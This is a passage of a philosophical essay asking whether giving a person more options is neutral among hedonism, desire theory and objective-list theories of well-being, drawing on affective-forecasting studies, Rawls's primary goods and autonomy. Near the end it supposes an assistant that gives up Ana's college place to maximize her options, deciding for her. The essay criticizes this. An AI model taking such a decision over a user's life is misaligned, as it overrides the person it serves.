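Suppose Gita has a free year and can spend it in three ways. She would enjoy surfing most, but she most wants to run her late mother's shop for one last year. Working on a problem in mathematics would bring her the most knowledge and achievement. The table shows how good each year would be for her on each theory, out of 10:

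| Gita's year | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfing | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| The shop | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 3 | 9 |

Now replace any one of these with two dull jobs, each worth 1 on every theory. Gita then has four options instead of three. The next table shows the value of the best option she has on each theory:

| Option set | Number of options | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
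|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Two dull jobs instead of surfing | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Two dull jobs instead of the shop | 4 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Two dull jobs instead of mathematics | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 |

Each replacement makes Gita's best option worse on exactly one theory and better on none. If a set is as good as its best option, all three theories agree that the original set is at least as good as each of the others. An agreed ranking would therefore put the original set first, but a count puts it last. This argument only compares numbers within the same column, so we don't have to compare a hedonist's 8 with a list theorist's 9.

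The count favours none of the theories here, because it treats the three replacements as equally good. An assistant that maximized the count would make whichever replacement was easiest, so ease would determine which theory's best option Gita lost. This is neutral in the way a coin toss is, but none of the theories gives the assistant a reason to make any of the replacements.

The theories can agree when Gita gains an option without losing any. If she gains a dull job and keeps her other three options, her best values on the theories are still 8, 9 and 9. If she gains a year that is better than surfing according to hedonism, her best value on hedonism rises above 8 and the others don't fall. If we judge a set of options by its best option, adding an option never makes the set worse on any theory.

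These comparisons assume that Gita takes the best option, but a different option is best on each theory, and she can take only one. Suppose she always does what she most wants. With the original three options, she runs the shop, which is worth 3 on hedonism and 4 on the list. Replacing surfing or mathematics makes no difference, because she wouldn't have chosen either. If we replace the shop, she takes up mathematics, which she wants slightly more than surfing. Her year is then much worse on the desire theory, but slightly better on hedonism and much better on the list.

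Adding an option can also make her worse off. If she could also choose a year that she wanted even more than the shop, but that was worth only 1 on hedonism and the list, she would choose it. A hedonist and a list theorist would both say that the new option made her life worse. So the theories agree about additions only if *Choice* is true on each of them.

### How well people choose

*Choice* fits the desire theory most easily, because people usually choose what they most want at the time. But people can fail to get what they want even when it is available. A woman who wants honest friends may choose deceitful ones because she can't tell the difference. The premise is also less plausible if only idealized desires count, since people choose with the knowledge they actually have.

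For *Choice* to hold on hedonism, people have to predict what they will enjoy. Many psychologists have found that people expect events to affect their feelings more strongly, or for longer, than the events actually do. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives two main causes of this *impact bias*. People concentrate on the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives, and they underestimate how well they will adapt. In an experiment described in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, 42 people predicted how positive they would feel if others accepted their offers. Their average prediction was 7.05, but the average they reported when their offers were accepted was 6.35. In a second experiment with 96 people, the averages were 6.94 and 6.34.

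This kind of error doesn't necessarily lead to bad choices. If Ana overestimates her enjoyment of every job by the same amount, she will still rank the jobs correctly and choose the one she would enjoy most. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the psychologists Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from 11 studies and found that people are often wrong about how strongly they will feel, but are better at predicting when they will feel more or less than usual.

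Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, found the same pattern over shorter periods. For a week, 209 people rated their feelings out of 100 several times a day, and each evening they predicted how they would feel the next day. On average, they overestimated their positive feelings the next day by only 2 or 3 points. They overestimated their negative feelings over the whole week by more, predicting 16 points above what they reported in the moment and 8 points above what they remembered at the end. People tended to know which days would be better than usual, but they exaggerated the difference. When someone expected a day to be 10 points more positive than her average, it was typically about 3 points more positive.

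Other studies report correlations between predicted and actual feelings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For positive feelings, the correlation was 0.45 in *Biased Affective Forecasting* and 0.72 in *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?*, where students predicted how they would feel while studying. About two thirds of the students' predictions were off by no more than half a point on the rating scale.

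These correlations compare different people, but suppose that the same figures applied to the options facing one person. If her predictions and her actual enjoyment both follow a bell curve, the chance that she correctly picks the more enjoyable of two options is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. This is about 65% if r is 0.45 and 76% if r is 0.72, compared with 50% if she guesses.

On average, the best of eleven options is about 1.59 standard deviations more enjoyable than a typical option, where a standard deviation measures how much options usually differ. If Ana picks the option she predicts she will enjoy most, she gets r times that gain on average. With an r of 0.45, she gains about 0.71 standard deviations, which is less than the 0.85 she would gain from only three options if she predicted perfectly. A hedonist therefore has some reason to want Ana to have more options,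 provided the new ones are as promising as the old. But an assistant might do more for her happiness by helping her predict what three jobs would be like than by finding eight more.

Ana's decision is probably harder than the ones in these studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues found that people predict their feelings about an event more accurately than their feelings in general some time later. On hedonism, Ana's well-being depends on how she will feel in general over several years, not on how she will feel about having become a nurse. People deciding whether to have a child face a similar difficulty. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* suggests that they try to imagine how it will feel to be a parent, but they have much less experience to draw on than someone predicting her mood tomorrow.

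People may also choose something other than what they expect to enjoy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two alternatives they would choose in imaginary situations, and which they thought would make them happier. The answers usually matched, with systematic exceptions. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status helped explain people's choices even after accounting for predicted happiness. A desire theorist has no reason to regard these exceptions as mistakes. A list theorist might approve of choosing purpose over happiness, but probably not of choosing status.

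For *Choice* to hold on an objective-list theory, people have to recognize the goods on the list and care about them. The orphan who grew up as a monk can't recognize what is good about gardening, and the man who counts blades of grass doesn't want to do mathematics. Offering him ten more branches of mathematics would give him ten more good options on the list theory without making his life any better. How well people recognize such goods is also difficult to test. We can ask them afterwards how they felt, but we can't tell whether they chose the better life on an objective list until we agree on the list.

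### When choosing is itself a burden

*Harmlessness* fails for people who make mistakes or face temptation, but it can also fail for someone who does neither. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who would most like someone else to decide to give her all of a sum of money. If she can choose between this and dividing the money herself, she feels responsible for the result and divides it equally, so having the choice leaves her with an outcome she likes less than being given everything.

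A hedonist will count any guilt Norma would feel about keeping the money as a harm, and a desire theorist can say that she would rather not have had the choice. But a list theorist who values fairness or taking responsibility may think the choice was good for her. So the theories can disagree about whether an extra option helps, even when nothing else changes.

The three theories can still agree in many ordinary cases, though the decision about Ana's deposit isn't one of them. If she keeps all her options, chooses well by each theory's standards and doesn't mind choosing, one more option leaves her at least as well off on all three.

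### Means that are useful for any plan of life

Rawls faced a similar problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it or what they would value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, they would still want *primary goods*, because they would need them to pursue whatever purposes they turned out to have. Primary goods include basic liberties, a free choice of occupation, access to positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. A designer who wants an assistant to enlarge Ana's options without knowing her goals can appeal to the same idea.

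Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that primary goods serve some plans of life better than others. Adrian Piper summarizes both objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. In *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, Schwartz criticized the assumption that people would prefer more primary goods to fewer. She argued that this assumption would help to create a society based on wanting more wealth, which would be unacceptable to someone who discovered that she was a socialist. Nagel argued that primary goods favour individualistic ideas of a good life over ideas that depend on relationships between people.

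Nagel's objection applies to options too. Suppose twelve neighbours want to spend their lives singing together in a choir that needs all of them. An assistant then finds each of them a job in another town, and each has an independent 5% chance of taking it. Everyone has gained an option, but the chance that all twelve will stay has fallen from 100% to 0.95¹², or about 54%. Counting each person's options includes the twelve gains but not the loss to the choir.

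Piper notes that both objections assume the people who choose the principles will also live in the resulting society. Someone could defend Rawls by denying that this is true in his thought experiment, but the same defence doesn't work for the assistant, because Ana will have to live with whatever options it leaves her.

Rawls defended primary goods more fully in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He accepted that they don't serve every aim, but thought it enough that they serve a "sufficiently wide range of ends". He argued that a society can't help everyone achieve their aims, whatever those are, and shouldn't try to, since some people want to oppress others. In the abstract of *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), he said it was a misunderstanding to see his view as "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism".

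Rawls also said that he based primary goods on an ideal of citizens, not on findings about what most people want. In this ideal, citizens can cooperate on fair terms and can form, revise and pursue their own ideas of a good life. Because they can revise their aims, they are responsible for adjusting those aims to a fair share of primary goods. Someone who is miserable without expensive wines therefore has no claim to a larger income than someone who is content with milk, bread and beans.

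This is a reasonable account of what citizens owe each other, but it doesn't show that primary goods are neutral among theories of well-being. In the same chapter, Rawls says that a person's share of primary goods is not meant to measure her psychological well-being, and that society should not evaluate people's ideas of the good. His ideal of the citizen also gives special importance to forming and revising one's own aims. A hedonist has no reason to give this the same importance unless it makes people happier.

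Rawls's defence also depends on leaving people to decide how to use their share. If Ana spends her savings on the music college, she has less wealth, but nothing has gone wrong, because wealth is meant to be used for such things. If we count her options instead, the same purchase is a loss. An assistant that followed Rawls would help ensure that Ana had a fair share of money and then let her spend it.

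### Autonomy as part of the good

Some list theorists include *autonomy*, running one's life according to one's own judgment. Having options may then be part of what is good for a person, not just a means to it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in 1987 that someone who chooses one option from ten exercises more agency than someone who has only one, because she also decides against the other nine. On this view, extra options can make Ana's life better even if she never takes them, doesn't enjoy having them and doesn't want them.

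As with the autonomy reason on Garnett's list, only a list theorist can accept this for everyone, so an objective based on it favors one kind of list theory.

A list theorist who values autonomy doesn't have to accept the count either. Suppose each option adds the same number of points for autonomy to the value of the best year open to Gita. Replacing mathematics with two dull jobs gives her one more option but lowers her best year's value on the list from 9 to 5. This would be an improvement only if each option added more than 4 points. Three more dull jobs would then add more than 12 points, which is more than the best possible year is worth on a ten-point scale.

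Autonomy more plausibly requires enough good options than as many options as possible. If Raz is right that only sufficiently good options contribute to autonomy, Gita's dull jobs might add nothing to hers.

Autonomy also depends on who makes the decisions. If Ana thinks about her future and pays the deposit, she is running her own life, even though she has only one option left. If the assistant gives up her place at the college to maximize her options, she has eleven left, but it has made the most important decision for her.
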